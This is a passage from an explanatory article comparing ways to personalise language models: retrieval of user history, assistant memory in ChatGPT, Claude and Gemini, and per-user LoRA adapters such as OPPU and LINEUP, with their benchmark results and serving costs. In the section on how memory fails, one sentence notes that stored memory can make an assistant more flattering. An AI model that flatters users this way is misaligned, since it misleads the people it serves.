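Retrieval did better, but the gap overstates its advantage. The 14.92% improvement comes from the selector, whose scores match those of the version that writes six answers for each request. BM25 alone improves the same scores by about 8% on average. The selector had also learned from many users' examples, whereas each adapter learned from one person's documents. Some adapters were not trained on the task they were tested on. For citations, they learned to write abstracts from titles, which helps explain why they stayed close to guessing when choosing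 between two papers.

Users with more records were more likely to benefit from an adapter in five of the seven tasks, but across all tasks they were less likely to benefit from retrieval, probably because the right record was harder to find. Salemi and Zamani conclude that retrieval suits people with little history and that adapters need more data. Their analysis counted only whether each user's result got better or worse, so it does not show how much history an adapter needs. The kind of history also mattered. In 17 of 18 cases where adapters made scholarly titles worse, the user was not the main author of most of the papers in their history.

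Later work has reported better results from training, though not on every task. Sui and colleagues' private adapters brought a much larger gain on movie tags, but they started from a model that had already learned the task from other people's data. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned models on other simulated users and reached 84.0% at matching jobs to interests, compared with 62.2% using profiles. At choosing a suitable way to help a user cope with distress, the fine-tuned models scored 18.0%, below the 21.5% that models scored without any history.

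### Sending the whole history

FlanT5-XXL was limited to 512 tokens in these tests. A year of the developer's messages would now fit in a single request, so she may not need retrieval. Hayashi and Shin compared the options on 180 four-choice questions from PersonaMem-v2.

| What the model received | Share of the history | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
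| Retrieved sentences | 4.7% | 40.6% | 54.4% |
| A summary | 5.5% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| The whole history | 100% | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| Only the snippet that reveals the preference | 1.1% | 58.9% | 70.0% |

Retrieval and summaries did about as well as the whole history while using a twentieth of the text. With so few questions, the differences among those three are too small to be significant. The last row is an ideal case because it requires someone to mark the right snippet in advance, but it shows that the rest of the history lowers accuracy. Retrieval found part of that snippet for only 61% of the questions, so better searching could raise accuracy further. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark for agents, also found that simply supplying more history had limited benefit.

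Supplying the whole history has an advantage over retrieving parts of it when a user's preferences change. In HorizonBench, where histories average 163,000 tokens, replacing the full history with retrieved messages lowered the accuracy of every model. For example, a search for messages relevant to a question about leadership can find a user's old statement about Socratic discussion but miss the later promotion that changed her preference, because the promotion isn't obviously related to the question. Even with the full history in context, the best of 25 models was right only 52.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

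Hayashi and Shin found a similar weakness when users had asked the assistant to forget a preference. On those questions, retrieval scored 16.7 points below the full history and summaries scored 33.3 points below it, because a short context can keep the preference but lose the request to forget it. They recommend deleting the preference from the stored history.

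## How assistants remember users between conversations

Retrieval selects parts of a user's unedited history for each request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also keep a memory, for which a language model reads the conversations, writes notes about the user and revises them when something changes. Only these notes change, while the model's weights stay the same for everyone.

### The memory cycle

Suppose the developer changes jobs. On Thursday 10 September 2026, she asks her assistant for help with a farewell email and mentions, "I start at a hospital software company on Monday. They write everything in Go."

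When a user mentions her new job while asking for help with an email, the system first has to notice that the job is worth remembering, even though she hasn't asked it to remember anything. A system that saves facts only when the user says "remember" will miss the new job, while one that saves everything will also store the restaurant for her farewell lunch.

Next, the assistant writes a note that makes sense outside the conversation. "Starts on Monday" will be misleading a week later, so the note should include the date: "Starts at a hospital software company on 14 September 2026. The company uses Go."

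The system then merges this note with the older ones and resolves any contradictions.

| Older note | What should happen to it |
|---|---|
| Works on payments at a company of 1,000 people | Becomes "worked on payments there until September 2026" |
| Her manager wants weekly updates as a list | Goes, or applies only to the old job |
| `chargeAgain` safely repeats a declined charge | Goes |
| Knows Python well | Stays |
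| Prefers short answers | Stays for now |

Only the first of these notes directly contradicts what she said. The second and third are out of date because a new job brings a new manager and new code, but the system has to infer this. The last is harder to judge because she is new to Go and may want longer explanations for a few months but never say so.

Some notes expire without any new message. On 14 September, "starts" should become "started", and a note about the farewell lunch should disappear.

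A week into her new job, the user asks how to retry a failed request, and the system chooses which of its saved notes about her to use. It can use them all if there are only a few, or search them if there are many. The notes on her new job, her knowledge of Python and her preference for short answers are relevant here, so the application adds them to the context with her question. The base model can then reply with a few lines of Go and compare them with Python.

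An early mistake in this cycle can do lasting damage because the application may insert a wrong note into dozens of conversations, whereas a wrong answer affects only one.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched memory in ChatGPT in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of how the feature has changed, explains that ChatGPT wrote to the list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The entries became outdated. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes the company's admission that entries could also contradict one another.

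On 10 April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a user's past conversations. The memory then had two parts, which OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* calls "saved memories" and "chat history". Chat history came from a process OpenAI named dreaming, in which a program goes through old chats in the background and writes down what seems useful. Dreaming could record a new job that the user mentioned in passing, but it was never good enough to replace saved memories.

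Dreaming V3, which OpenAI released in June 2026, is meant to work without that list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a prose profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel. The program revises the profile as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Rereading the chats of hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI began offering the system to free users only after it had cut the amount needed to serve them to about a fifth.

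According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for personal context when this is likely to improve the response, rather than searching the chat history for every reply. The context may include files and connected apps such as Gmail.

Some people preferred the old list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes having used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and calls the change disruptive. This is only one complaint, but periodic automatic rewriting is a real drawback for users who need a rule to keep its exact wording. Such rules fit better in ChatGPT's custom instructions, which users write themselves. Some users can also switch back to the saved list.

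### Claude and Claude Code

Anthropic first let users ask Claude to search their past chats in August 2025, then added automatic memory for business customers in September, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025) reports. The programmer Simon Willison found that the search used two tools, one for finding past conversations on a subject and one for listing recent ones. Each use of a tool appeared in the chat, so he could see when Claude consulted his history. He had complained that ChatGPT's memory "dossier" lacked this transparency.

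Claude's automatic memory was at first a single summary that a program updated every 24 hours. Anthropic has since moved most users to a list of separate topics that Claude edits during the conversation, as described in *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. If a user mentions a new job in one chat, Claude can use that information in the next without waiting for a daily update. Each project has its own memory, which keeps unrelated work separate.

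By default, Claude doesn't store information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude can take into account in recipes only if the user has allowed it to store sensitive topics. Claude never stores some facts, including criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks.

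Claude Code keeps its own notes in addition to the instruction files that people write. *How Claude Code Memory Works*, a guide from the software company Fast.io, gives the example of a developer who tells Claude to use one package manager instead of another. If Claude judges that the correction will be useful again, it saves a note in a folder for that codebase, which holds a short index and separate files for details. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes at the start of each session, according to Anthropic, so an entry further down may have no effect.

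The notes belong to a codebase, so the developer starts her new job with an empty folder. She leaves behind the obsolete note about `chargeAgain`, but also anything Claude had noted there about how she likes to work.

Anthropic warns that if two instructions given to Claude Code conflict, it may pick one arbitrarily. A command can check the instruction files for outdated or conflicting lines, but it changes nothing until the user approves. Even a clear instruction is only text in the context, and the model may not follow it, so a company that wants to prevent an action needs a setting or script that blocks it.

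### Gemini and moving between assistants

Gemini can draw on a user's Gmail, Photos and Search history as well as past chats, if the user grants access. This gives it facts the user never told it. On 26 March 2026, Google also introduced a feature for importing memories from rival assistants. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026), the company's announcement, presents this as a way for users to avoid starting over with an assistant that doesn't know them.

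A user can transfer information about herself from another assistant to Gemini in two ways. In the first, she copies a prompt from Gemini into the other assistant, which replies with a summary of the information it has about her, and she pastes that summary into Gemini. In the second, she downloads her full chat history from the other company and uploads it to Gemini as a ZIP file. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* gives instructions for ChatGPT and Claude and a limit of 5 gigabytes per file.

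The summary is short and easy to check, but the old assistant selects what goes into it. If ChatGPT's memory still lists the developer's old employer, Gemini will start with the same mistake. The full history includes the message announcing her new job, but Gemini has to find it among everything else.

Gemini's memory import works only with personal accounts. Google first left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, then announced the feature for British users in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Claude can import and export memories too, although Anthropic still calls this experimental.

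Memory is easy to move between assistants because it is stored as text, which any language model can read. This also lets a provider replace its base model and keep every user's notes.

### Reading and deleting a memory

Users can also read and correct a memory stored as text. Claude's settings list a short file for each topic, so the developer can open the one about her work and change the employer. Users can correct ChatGPT's summary page too, but it shows only part of what the assistant may use. OpenAI acknowledges that the list of sources under a reply can also be incomplete.

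Deleting a fact takes more care because it may be stored in several places. If the developer wants to remove her old employer from ChatGPT, she may have to delete a saved memory, the chat in which she mentioned the company and any file that names it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete its source. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

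Anthropic's redesign of Claude's memory made it harder for users to delete what Claude has stored from a conversation. Deleting the conversation used to remove its contents from Claude's summary within a day, but the notes Claude now keeps stay until the user deletes them separately.

In a company account, the employer also has some control. When an owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise account turns memory off, Anthropic immediately deletes the notes of everyone in the organisation. Owners cannot view an employee's individual memories in the product, but administrators can export them with the organisation's other data. The developer's old employer may therefore keep what an assistant learned about her at work.

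OpenAI may use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off, and Google also uses imported chats for training. This training affects the weights of a later model that everyone shares, so it does not personalise the model for one user.

### How often memory works, and how it fails

OpenAI tests ChatGPT on three abilities, according to The Decoder, which reports the scores. Its score for recalling facts about the user rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the June 2026 system. Its score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. It scored 75.1% on questions whose right answer changes over time, up from 52.2% a year earlier.

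These are large gains, but OpenAI designed the tests for its own product, and its examples are fairly easy. In one, a vegetarian asks for meal ideas and the assistant should suggest vegetarian food. Such a question can show that the assistant forgot a preference, but not that it applied one where it didn't belong, which was the usual mistake in PairPref.

OpenAI documents stale facts better than other errors. In its example, a user back home in California asks for takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT recommends restaurants in Singapore because it hasn't registered that the user's trip there is over. A program can correct many such notes by checking the date. Noticing that an event in someone's life has changed what they want is much harder. Even the best model often missed such changes on HorizonBench, so OpenAI's 75.1% probably overstates how well an assistant would handle the developer's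 change of job.

Notes can also omit an update, as they did with requests to forget a preference in Hayashi and Shin's test. Wrong inferences are harder to detect because later messages may never contradict them. A product that made a mistake like the one Zhang and colleagues describe, wrongly inferring that a user is learning French, could bring up French lessons for months unless the user opened the memory page and deleted the note. Even when every note is accurate, memory can leak private facts or make an assistant more flattering.

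### Training past conversations into an adapter

An assistant could instead store past conversations in added weights. Magister, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On the Way to LLM Personalization*, using a method called PLUM. They trained one LoRA adapter on 100 conversations, each consisting of a human-written question and an answer from Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

The same model first turned each conversation into questions and answers, such as "Did we discuss…?" with the answer "yes". It also wrote questions about related subjects the conversation had not covered, with the answer "no". Without these, the model answered "yes" to every question. Filtering left 3,726 pairs. Training went through the pairs from one conversation ten times before moving on to the next, so a system could delete each conversation after training the adapter on it.

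Each training example began with the same instructions, which the model soon learned to predict. This lowered the average error without teaching it much about the conversations. Magister and colleagues therefore gave the questions and answers ten times as much weight:

L = H(instructions) + 10 · H(question and answer)

L is the quantity that training reduces, and H is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct tokens a low probability. Accuracy was 81.5% with the extra weight and 41% with the ordinary formula.

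The test had 200 new questions, two for each conversation, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The comparison method kept the conversations as text and used BM25 to retrieve records for each question.

| Method | "Yes" questions | "No" questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the conversations | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Retrieved summaries (best result) | 67% | 81% | 74.0% |
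| PLUM | 71% | 92% | 81.5% |
| Retrieved question-answer pairs | 73% | 94% | 83.5% |
| Retrieved conversations | 84% | 89% | 86.5% |
| The right conversation, supplied directly | 100% | 79% | 89.5% |

Retrieval from the same question-answer pairs beat PLUM by only four questions out of 200, which could easily be chance. Retrieval from the original conversations beat PLUM by ten. PLUM beat the summaries, which had probably lost some details. Of these baselines, the summaries are the most similar to the notes in a product's memory.

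The result for PLUM may be somewhat too high, because Magister and colleagues compared many training settings on the same 200 questions and the method was sensitive to those settings. The model scored 70.5% after five passes through each conversation and 71.5% after fifteen, but after twenty it produced incoherent sentences and scored zero. The adapter also failed to learn some conversations, although it showed no sign of forgetting earlier ones as training went on.

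The questions were also easier than the tasks a user needs memory for. The developer wants her assistant to use what she said about Go when it writes code for her, and a model that can confirm they discussed Go may still not do that. The test also didn't include conversations that contradict each other. If she changed jobs, a system with a text memory could replace the line about her employer. PLUM would have to train the adapter on the new fact, which might not override the old one, and she couldn't read the adapter to check.

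The text also takes up less storage. An adapter of this size has roughly 42 million weights, or 84 megabytes at two bytes each, while 100 short conversations fit in less than one megabyte. Unlike text, the adapter adds nothing to the context, but it works only with the model it was trained on. If the provider replaced Llama 3, it would have to train every user's adapter again, and by then it might have deleted the conversations needed to do so.

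## Training a small part of the model for each user

PLUM used an adapter to recall past conversations. Most private adapters are instead meant to learn habits that no single record shows, such as how a person tags films or words a title. An adapter can draw on hundreds of records at once, but someone has to train, store and run separate weights for every user.

### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The model represents each token as a vector x, and multiplying x by a matrix W produces another vector, Wx. In Llama 2 7B, the 2023 model used in most of the experiments below, these vectors have 4,096 numbers, so a matrix that turns one into another of the same length has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights.

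Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. The difference between the new matrix W′ and the old one is then another table of 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and builds the difference from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + sBA

A has r rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and the constant s scales the change. The number r, called the rank, is usually small, such as 8 or 16.

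For example, with a rank of 1, if B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (3, 0, 1), their product is a 3-by-3 table with the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). The table's nine numbers come from only six, but every row has to be a multiple of A, so most 3-by-3 tables can't be produced this way.

For an input x, the model computes Wx + sB(Ax). A reduces the 4,096 numbers of x to r numbers, and B expands those back to 4,096. An adapter of rank 8 can therefore change a matrix's output in only eight directions, and the input determines how much it changes in each. In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) say LoRA is based on the observation that the difference fine-tuning makes has low rank.

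Developers usually start B at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. Training then adjusts only the numbers in A and B.

### How much space adapters take

At rank 8, A and B together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, which is 1/256 of the full matrix. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning*, adapted two matrices in each of Llama 2's 32 layers. These are the query and value matrices, which help determine which earlier tokens the model draws on and what it takes from them. The result is 64 matrices and 4,194,304 numbers, and Sui and colleagues give the same total of 4.19 million for this configuration. It is about 0.06% of the model's weights. (Tan and colleagues list 0.01% for LoRA and 0.06% for a smaller kind of adapter, but they seem to have swapped the two figures.)

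At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, one adapter takes 8.4 megabytes. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives the total storage for N users as S_b + N·S_a bytes, where S_b is the size of the base model and S_a is the size of each adapter. Storing a full copy of the model for each user would take N·S_b bytes.

| Users | Private adapters, besides one base model | Full copies of Llama 2 7B |
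|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 megabytes | 13.5 gigabytes |
| 1,000 | 8.4 gigabytes | 13.5 terabytes |
| 1,000,000 | 8.4 terabytes | 13.5 petabytes |

An adapter's size depends on the size of the model, the rank and the number of matrices it covers. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) uses the rule of thumb that an adapter is 1% of the model's size, and gives an example of 2 gigabytes per adapter. At that size, a million adapters would take up 2 petabytes.

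### OPPU: one private adapter per user

Tan and colleagues call their method OPPU (One PEFT Per User). PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, covers LoRA and similar techniques. They tested OPPU on seven LaMP tasks. For each task, they set aside about 100 users with the longest histories and trained Llama 2 on everyone else's examples to teach it the task. They then froze this model and trained a new adapter for each user they had set aside, using that user's history.

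For movie tags, each training example pairs a film's description with the tag the user gave it. Training adjusts the adapter to make that tag more probable, and goes through the user's history three times. When the history has no such pairs, as with old tweets, the adapter learns to predict the next token of the text. In a version that also uses retrieval, each example includes similar records from earlier in the history. Tan and colleagues excluded later records, which a real system would not yet have.

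Training 100 adapters one after another took between 12 minutes and 12 hours, or about 7 seconds to 7 minutes each. A provider can save some of this time by training several adapters together, because they can share one pass through the frozen model (*ALTO*, 2026).

| Task | No history | Four retrieved records | Private adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (accuracy) | 0.659 | 0.691 | 0.683 | 0.723 |
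| News category (accuracy) | 0.787 | 0.832 | 0.810 | 0.838 |
| Movie tags (accuracy) | 0.478 | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.645 |
| Product rating (mean error, lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| News headline (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Scholarly title (ROUGE-1) | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Tweet paraphrase (ROUGE-1) | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

The private adapter outperformed the model without user history on all seven tasks. But retrieving four records worked better than the adapter on five tasks, and adding the adapter to retrieval often improved little on retrieval alone, with a gain of 0.001 for headlines. Adapters still did better here than in Salemi and Zamani's results, probably because the model had first been trained on each task and the users had long histories.

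The shared first stage greatly improves accuracy. *PerFit* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a personalised LoRA chose the right news category 59.1% of the time, while a collective LoRA trained on many users' data reached 78.7%. OPPU, which trains a collective LoRA and then a personalised one, reached 81.0%.

An adapter has an advantage over retrieval when the user's history contains nothing close to the request. Tan and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 100 records least similar to each request. For scholarly titles, the adapter scored 0.493, while retrieving one record scored 0.475, no better than using no history. For citations, the adapter stayed at 0.683, while retrieval dropped from 0.659 to 0.626.

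The adapter also needs the right kind of examples. When Tan and colleagues trained it on film descriptions without the tags, accuracy was 48.6%, close to the 47.8% without any history. The developer's commit messages are good examples of how she writes them, but her chats are a problem because they contain an assistant's explanations, including the long ones she disliked. An adapter trained to predict those replies would learn to write more of them.

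An adapter trained on a short history can overfit. The average user in the movie task had tagged 56 films, and a tag is about two tokens long, so roughly 110 tokens of answers have to determine 4.19 million numbers. Many settings of those numbers would reproduce the tags, but some would do badly on the next film. Tan and colleagues used a low learning rate, few passes through the data and a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. They sampled 20 users at each of several activity levels and found that adapters helped at every level, but more when histories were longer.

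Sui and colleagues tested OPPU more strictly by shortening the same journalists' histories. With one old article, OPPU chose the right news category 79.3% of the time, compared with 78.3% without a private adapter. Accuracy was still 79.3% with 32 articles and reached 80.1% with the full history, which averaged 220 articles. Cautious training seems to have kept the adapter from reducing accuracy, but the adapter learned very little from a few dozen examples.

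OPPU trains each user's adapter on their entire history, so the adapter also blends old habits with new ones. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a user's interests can change or conflict over time.

### Running many adapters on one server

A provider can compute W + sBA once and store the result. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the base model, but it takes up as much space and serves only one user. This uses the GPU, the processor that runs the model, inefficiently. A GPU is most efficient when it handles many requests in a batch, because it has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and one reading can serve the whole batch. With short texts, Chen and colleagues measured 11 milliseconds per step for one request and 13 for a batch of 32.

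Punica and a similar system, *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023), therefore compute the two parts separately. The GPU computes Wx for all the requests in the batch at once, since all users share W. A specialised program then computes sB(Ax) for each request, using that user's adapter, and adds the result to Wx. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the adapter's part takes 1/256 as many multiplications as the base model's.

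Only the adapters for the current batch have to be in the GPU's memory. S-LoRA keeps the rest in the server's main memory, which is larger and cheaper. A server with 512 gigabytes of main memory could hold about 60,000 adapters of 8.4 megabytes. When a request arrives, Punica copies in the adapter in about 2 milliseconds while the GPU continues with other requests. S-LoRA loads the adapters for queued requests before their turn.

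The GPU's memory also has to hold the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in the current conversations. The cache grows as answers get longer, and adapters of different sizes are loaded and removed, so memory can end up with many gaps too small to use. S-LoRA divides the space into equal pages, each of which can hold part of an adapter or part of the cache.

Sheng and colleagues reported that S-LoRA could serve thousands of adapters from one GPU and process up to four times as many requests as the 2023 version of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Chen and colleagues reported 12 times the throughput of existing systems, with a delay of 2 milliseconds per token.

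The delay can be much longer when a batch contains many different adapters. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of vLLM from September 2026 with 256 simultaneous requests. Increasing the number of adapters from 8 to 128 raised the time per step from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds for Mistral 7B, and from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for a smaller Llama model. Private adapters are the hardest case because two requests can share one only if they come from the same person, so a batch of requests from 256 people would need 256 adapters.

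The extra arithmetic is small, and most of the delay comes from memory reads and unneeded blocks of work. The GPU has to read each adapter from memory, even to serve a single request. For each adapter, vLLM also reserves enough blocks of work to serve the full batch. In a batch of 256 requests, an adapter with ten requests needs one block but gets sixteen, and the GPU spends time starting and closing the other fifteen.

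LoRazor reserves only about as many blocks as the busiest adapters need. With 128 adapters, this change alone raised throughput to 2.33 times vLLM's on the Llama model and 2.44 times on Mistral, without removing any of the adapters' calculations. LoRazor can also switch an adapter off partway through an answer and generate the rest with the base model. Together, the two changes raised throughput to as much as 3.02 times vLLM's, but accuracy fell by 1.82 percentage points on average. The adapters in these tests were trained for mathematics, database queries, medicine and science. An adapter for a person's writing style may be needed until the last word, so switching it off early could reduce quality more.

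Providers have to split large models across several GPUs, which makes adapters harder to serve efficiently. By default, vLLM copies parts of each adapter to every GPU, which wastes memory and computation. S-LoRA's method, now an option in vLLM, splits those parts too, but the GPUs then have to exchange intermediate results. *Block-Diagonal LoRA for Eliminating Communication Overhead in Tensor Parallel LoRA Serving* (2025) avoids this exchange by restricting the structure of the adapter's matrices.

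### How much of a private adapter is personal

If two users' adapters are largely the same, the provider pays to train and store much the same thing twice. Tan and colleagues compared the adapters of 100 users and found that most cosine similarities were between 0.4 and 0.7. Some of that similarity may exist because the adapters all started training from the same random values, if they did.

In October 2026, Sui and colleagues published a more careful analysis of OPPU adapters. They looked at the product sBA, the change an adapter makes to a matrix. For each of the 64 matrices, they took the adapters of one group of users and found the 32 output directions that these adapters used most. They then took a user from outside the group and calculated how much of that user's change lay along the same directions:

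coverage = ‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

Here D is the user's change sBA, the columns of Q are the 32 directions, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which Sui and colleagues call its energy. The output has 4,096 dimensions, so 32 random directions would capture 32/4,096, or 0.78%, of D's energy on average. The directions learned from other users captured between 54.1% and 67.9%.

Much of this overlap could come from the task, since all the adapters for movie tags learn from films and tags. Sui and colleagues checked this by mixing all users' examples together, splitting them randomly into groups of the original sizes, and training an adapter on each group as if it came from one user.

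| Task | Directions from real users | Directions from imaginary users |
|---|---|---|
| Movie tags | 54.1% | 37.7% |
| News categories | 62.1% | 41.1% |
| Scholarly titles | 67.9% | 53.6% |
| Tweets | 62.0% | 46.2% |

Even the directions from imaginary users captured a large part of the real users' changes, and that part seems to reflect the material or the training procedure rather than anyone's habits. The directions from real users captured 14.3 to 21.0 percentage points more, which suggests that people also differ from one another in recurring ways.

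The personal share of an adapter may be larger than a third to a half. Two journalists can use the same direction in opposite ways, one leaning towards "politics" and the other away from it, and squaring the numbers hides this difference. A small change may also affect the answer more than a large one.

Sui and colleagues also measured how useful the shared directions were. They kept each user's adapter fixed, slightly strengthened one direction at a time and calculated whether the user's real answer became more probable. For news categories, the ranking of eight directions had an average correlation of 0.400 between two requests from the same user and 0.059 between requests from different users. For movie tags, the figures were 0.145 and 0.008. The relative usefulness of the directions is therefore somewhat consistent across each user's requests.

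But differences between a user's own requests also accounted for 61.3% of the variation in usefulness for news categories and 82.7% for movie tags. This is a problem for OPPU because it applies the same change to everything a user asks. For example, adapting the model to a user's taste for dark comedies may help it tag one film correctly but cause it to tag another wrongly.

### Adapters that users share

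Several designs reduce how much the system has to learn separately for each user. Liu and colleagues' survey describes one, Per-Pcs, which trains full private adapters for a selected group of users and cuts them into pieces. For a new user, it chooses suitable pieces one after another and assembles them into an adapter without further training. This avoids training an adapter for each new user but may not reduce storage. In the version that Sui and colleagues tested for product ratings, the assembled adapter took 16.8 megabytes per user. A provider could presumably store a list of the pieces instead and rebuild the adapter when needed.

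MTA (merge-then-adapt) also starts with the adapters of selected users. It merges the ones most relevant to a new user, then trains another small adapter on that user's history. Sui and colleagues calculate that it takes 20 megabytes per user, more than twice as much as OPPU.

P2P, the method in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, uses a second neural network, called a hypernetwork, to generate the adapter. The hypernetwork takes in a profile of the user and some retrieved history and produces all the numbers in A and B. It is trained on many users' data, so it can produce an adapter for a new user without further training. The provider can discard the adapter after each request, but the hypernetwork takes up 615 megabytes.

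PerFit changes the vectors that pass through the model without changing its weight matrices. Liu and colleagues ran each user's requests with and without relevant personal material, averaged the vectors in each case, and took the difference. On three tasks, one to four dimensions explained 80% of the variation in these differences. The personal material shifted most users' vectors in a common direction, with further shifts that differed between users.

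PerFit therefore trains a shared shift on everyone's data and then a personal shift for each user. Both have the form

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Mh + b − Rh)

where h is a vector inside the model. R reads off a few coordinates of h, Mh + b calculates new values for them, and Rᵀ writes the difference back into the full vector. R, M and b are small enough that the private part needs between 65,536 and 786,432 numbers, depending on the task. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, PerFit scored 63.0% on movie tags and OPPU 60.0%. The two tied on product ratings, and OPPU did better on tweets.

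### LINEUP: eight numbers per user

Sui and colleagues used their findings to design LINEUP, which stores nearly everything in shared weights. It has a bank of 32 factors, each a rank-4 LoRA adapter, and no factor belongs to a particular user. LINEUP learns the factors together from the data of many source users, who do not appear in the test.

When a user makes a request, LINEUP first turns her history into a vector by averaging the model's vectors for the words in it. From this vector it calculates a score sₖ for each factor k and keeps the 4 or 16 factors with the highest scores. It then turns the request into a vector in a similar way and adjusts the scores:

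zₖ = sₖ + λqₖ

Here qₖ is the score that factor k gets from the request, and λ sets how much the request counts. The four factors with the highest zₖ become active, with weights that add up to 1:

wₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The model replaces the matrix W with W + Σ wₖFₖ, where Fₖ is the change that factor k makes to the matrix and wₖ sets how much of that change is added. The values of wₖ can differ between two requests from the same person.

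In a second stage, LINEUP corrects for what the mixture does not capture by changing the internal vector h in one to three of the model's middle layers. The new vector is h′ = h + Vc, where V is a shared matrix for that layer and c is the user's private code of eight numbers. A shared formula first estimates c from the user's history, and then ten training steps on examples from that history refine c alone. A penalty for moving c far from its starting point limits overfitting.

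The eight numbers take 16 bytes per user, and the shared parts take 151 megabytes. A million users would therefore need 167 megabytes, compared with 8.4 terabytes for OPPU. This excludes each user's history, which LINEUP uses to choose the factors. A system could store the 32 scores instead of the history, which would add 64 bytes per user. Because of the size of the shared bank, LINEUP needs less space than OPPU only with 17 or more users, and less than PerFit only with 95 or more.

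Sui and colleagues compared the methods on six LaMP tasks and ran each three times. The table gives average results for five. Rating results are mean errors, so lower is better. Sizes marked with an asterisk vary by task.

| Method | Private weights per user | Movie tags | News categories | Ratings | Titles | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task training only | None | 0.470 | 0.783 | 0.221 | 0.477 | 0.520 |
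| One retrieved record | None | 0.552 | 0.817 | 0.216 | 0.504 | 0.561 |
| OPPU | 8.4 MB | 0.619 | 0.801 | 0.181 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| PerFit | 1.6 MB* | 0.632 | 0.818 | 0.172 | 0.524 | 0.526 |
| Per-Pcs | 16.8 MB* | 0.503 | – | 0.217 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| P2P | None | 0.521 | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.518 | 0.548 |
| MTA | 20.0 MB* | 0.526 | – | 0.204 | 0.537 | – |
| LINEUP | 16 bytes | 0.645 | 0.822 | 0.152 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

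LINEUP had the best average on all 12 measures that Sui and colleagues report, including those for headlines. It also led on three tasks with longer texts. For product reviews, its ROUGE-1 score was 0.402, compared with 0.346 for OPPU.

The private code accounts for little of the gain in accuracy. On movie tags, the shared factors alone raised accuracy from 0.470 to 0.634. Adding the initial guess at the code raised it to 0.639, and training the code raised it to 0.645. This last gain is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. The user's history still matters because it determines the candidate factors in LINEUP. When Sui and colleagues replaced those candidates with random ones, accuracy fell to 0.497.

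Sharing also helps new users. With one old article per journalist, LINEUP chose the right news category 80.6% of the time, compared with 79.3% for OPPU. PerFit scored 67.9%, more than ten points below the model with no private training, and needed a long history to become one of the best methods. Retrieving the one available article also lowered accuracy, to 75.0%.

### The limits of one benchmark

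Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests of Llama 2 on LaMP, so the methods' success may depend partly on the same few datasets. Some of these datasets are very small. The title task has 107 test items, the tweet task has 109, and the rating task has 112. On the rating task, the difference between OPPU's mean error and LINEUP's adds up to about three stars across all 112 reviews.

Sui and colleagues' comparison also tests a weak form of retrieval, in which the model is given only one record. In Tan and colleagues' earlier tests, which used the same base model and method of choosing users, four retrieved records gave 83.2% accuracy on news categories, compared with LINEUP's 82.2%. OPPU combined with four records matched LINEUP's 64.5% on movie tags. Differences between the two sets of runs could explain gaps this small, but it remains uncertain whether LINEUP is better than good retrieval.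 None of these comparisons includes the simple classifier that did well on movie tags in Salemi and colleagues' tests.

The headline results suggest that adapters may learn more about the task than about the user. Training OPPU's adapters on one old article per journalist raised ROUGE-1 from 0.186 to 0.215. Using each journalist's full history, an average of 270 articles, added only 0.001. One article can hardly teach a model a journalist's style, so most of the gain probably comes from further training in writing headlines. Training each adapter on a different journalist's article would test this, but Sui and colleagues do not report such a test.

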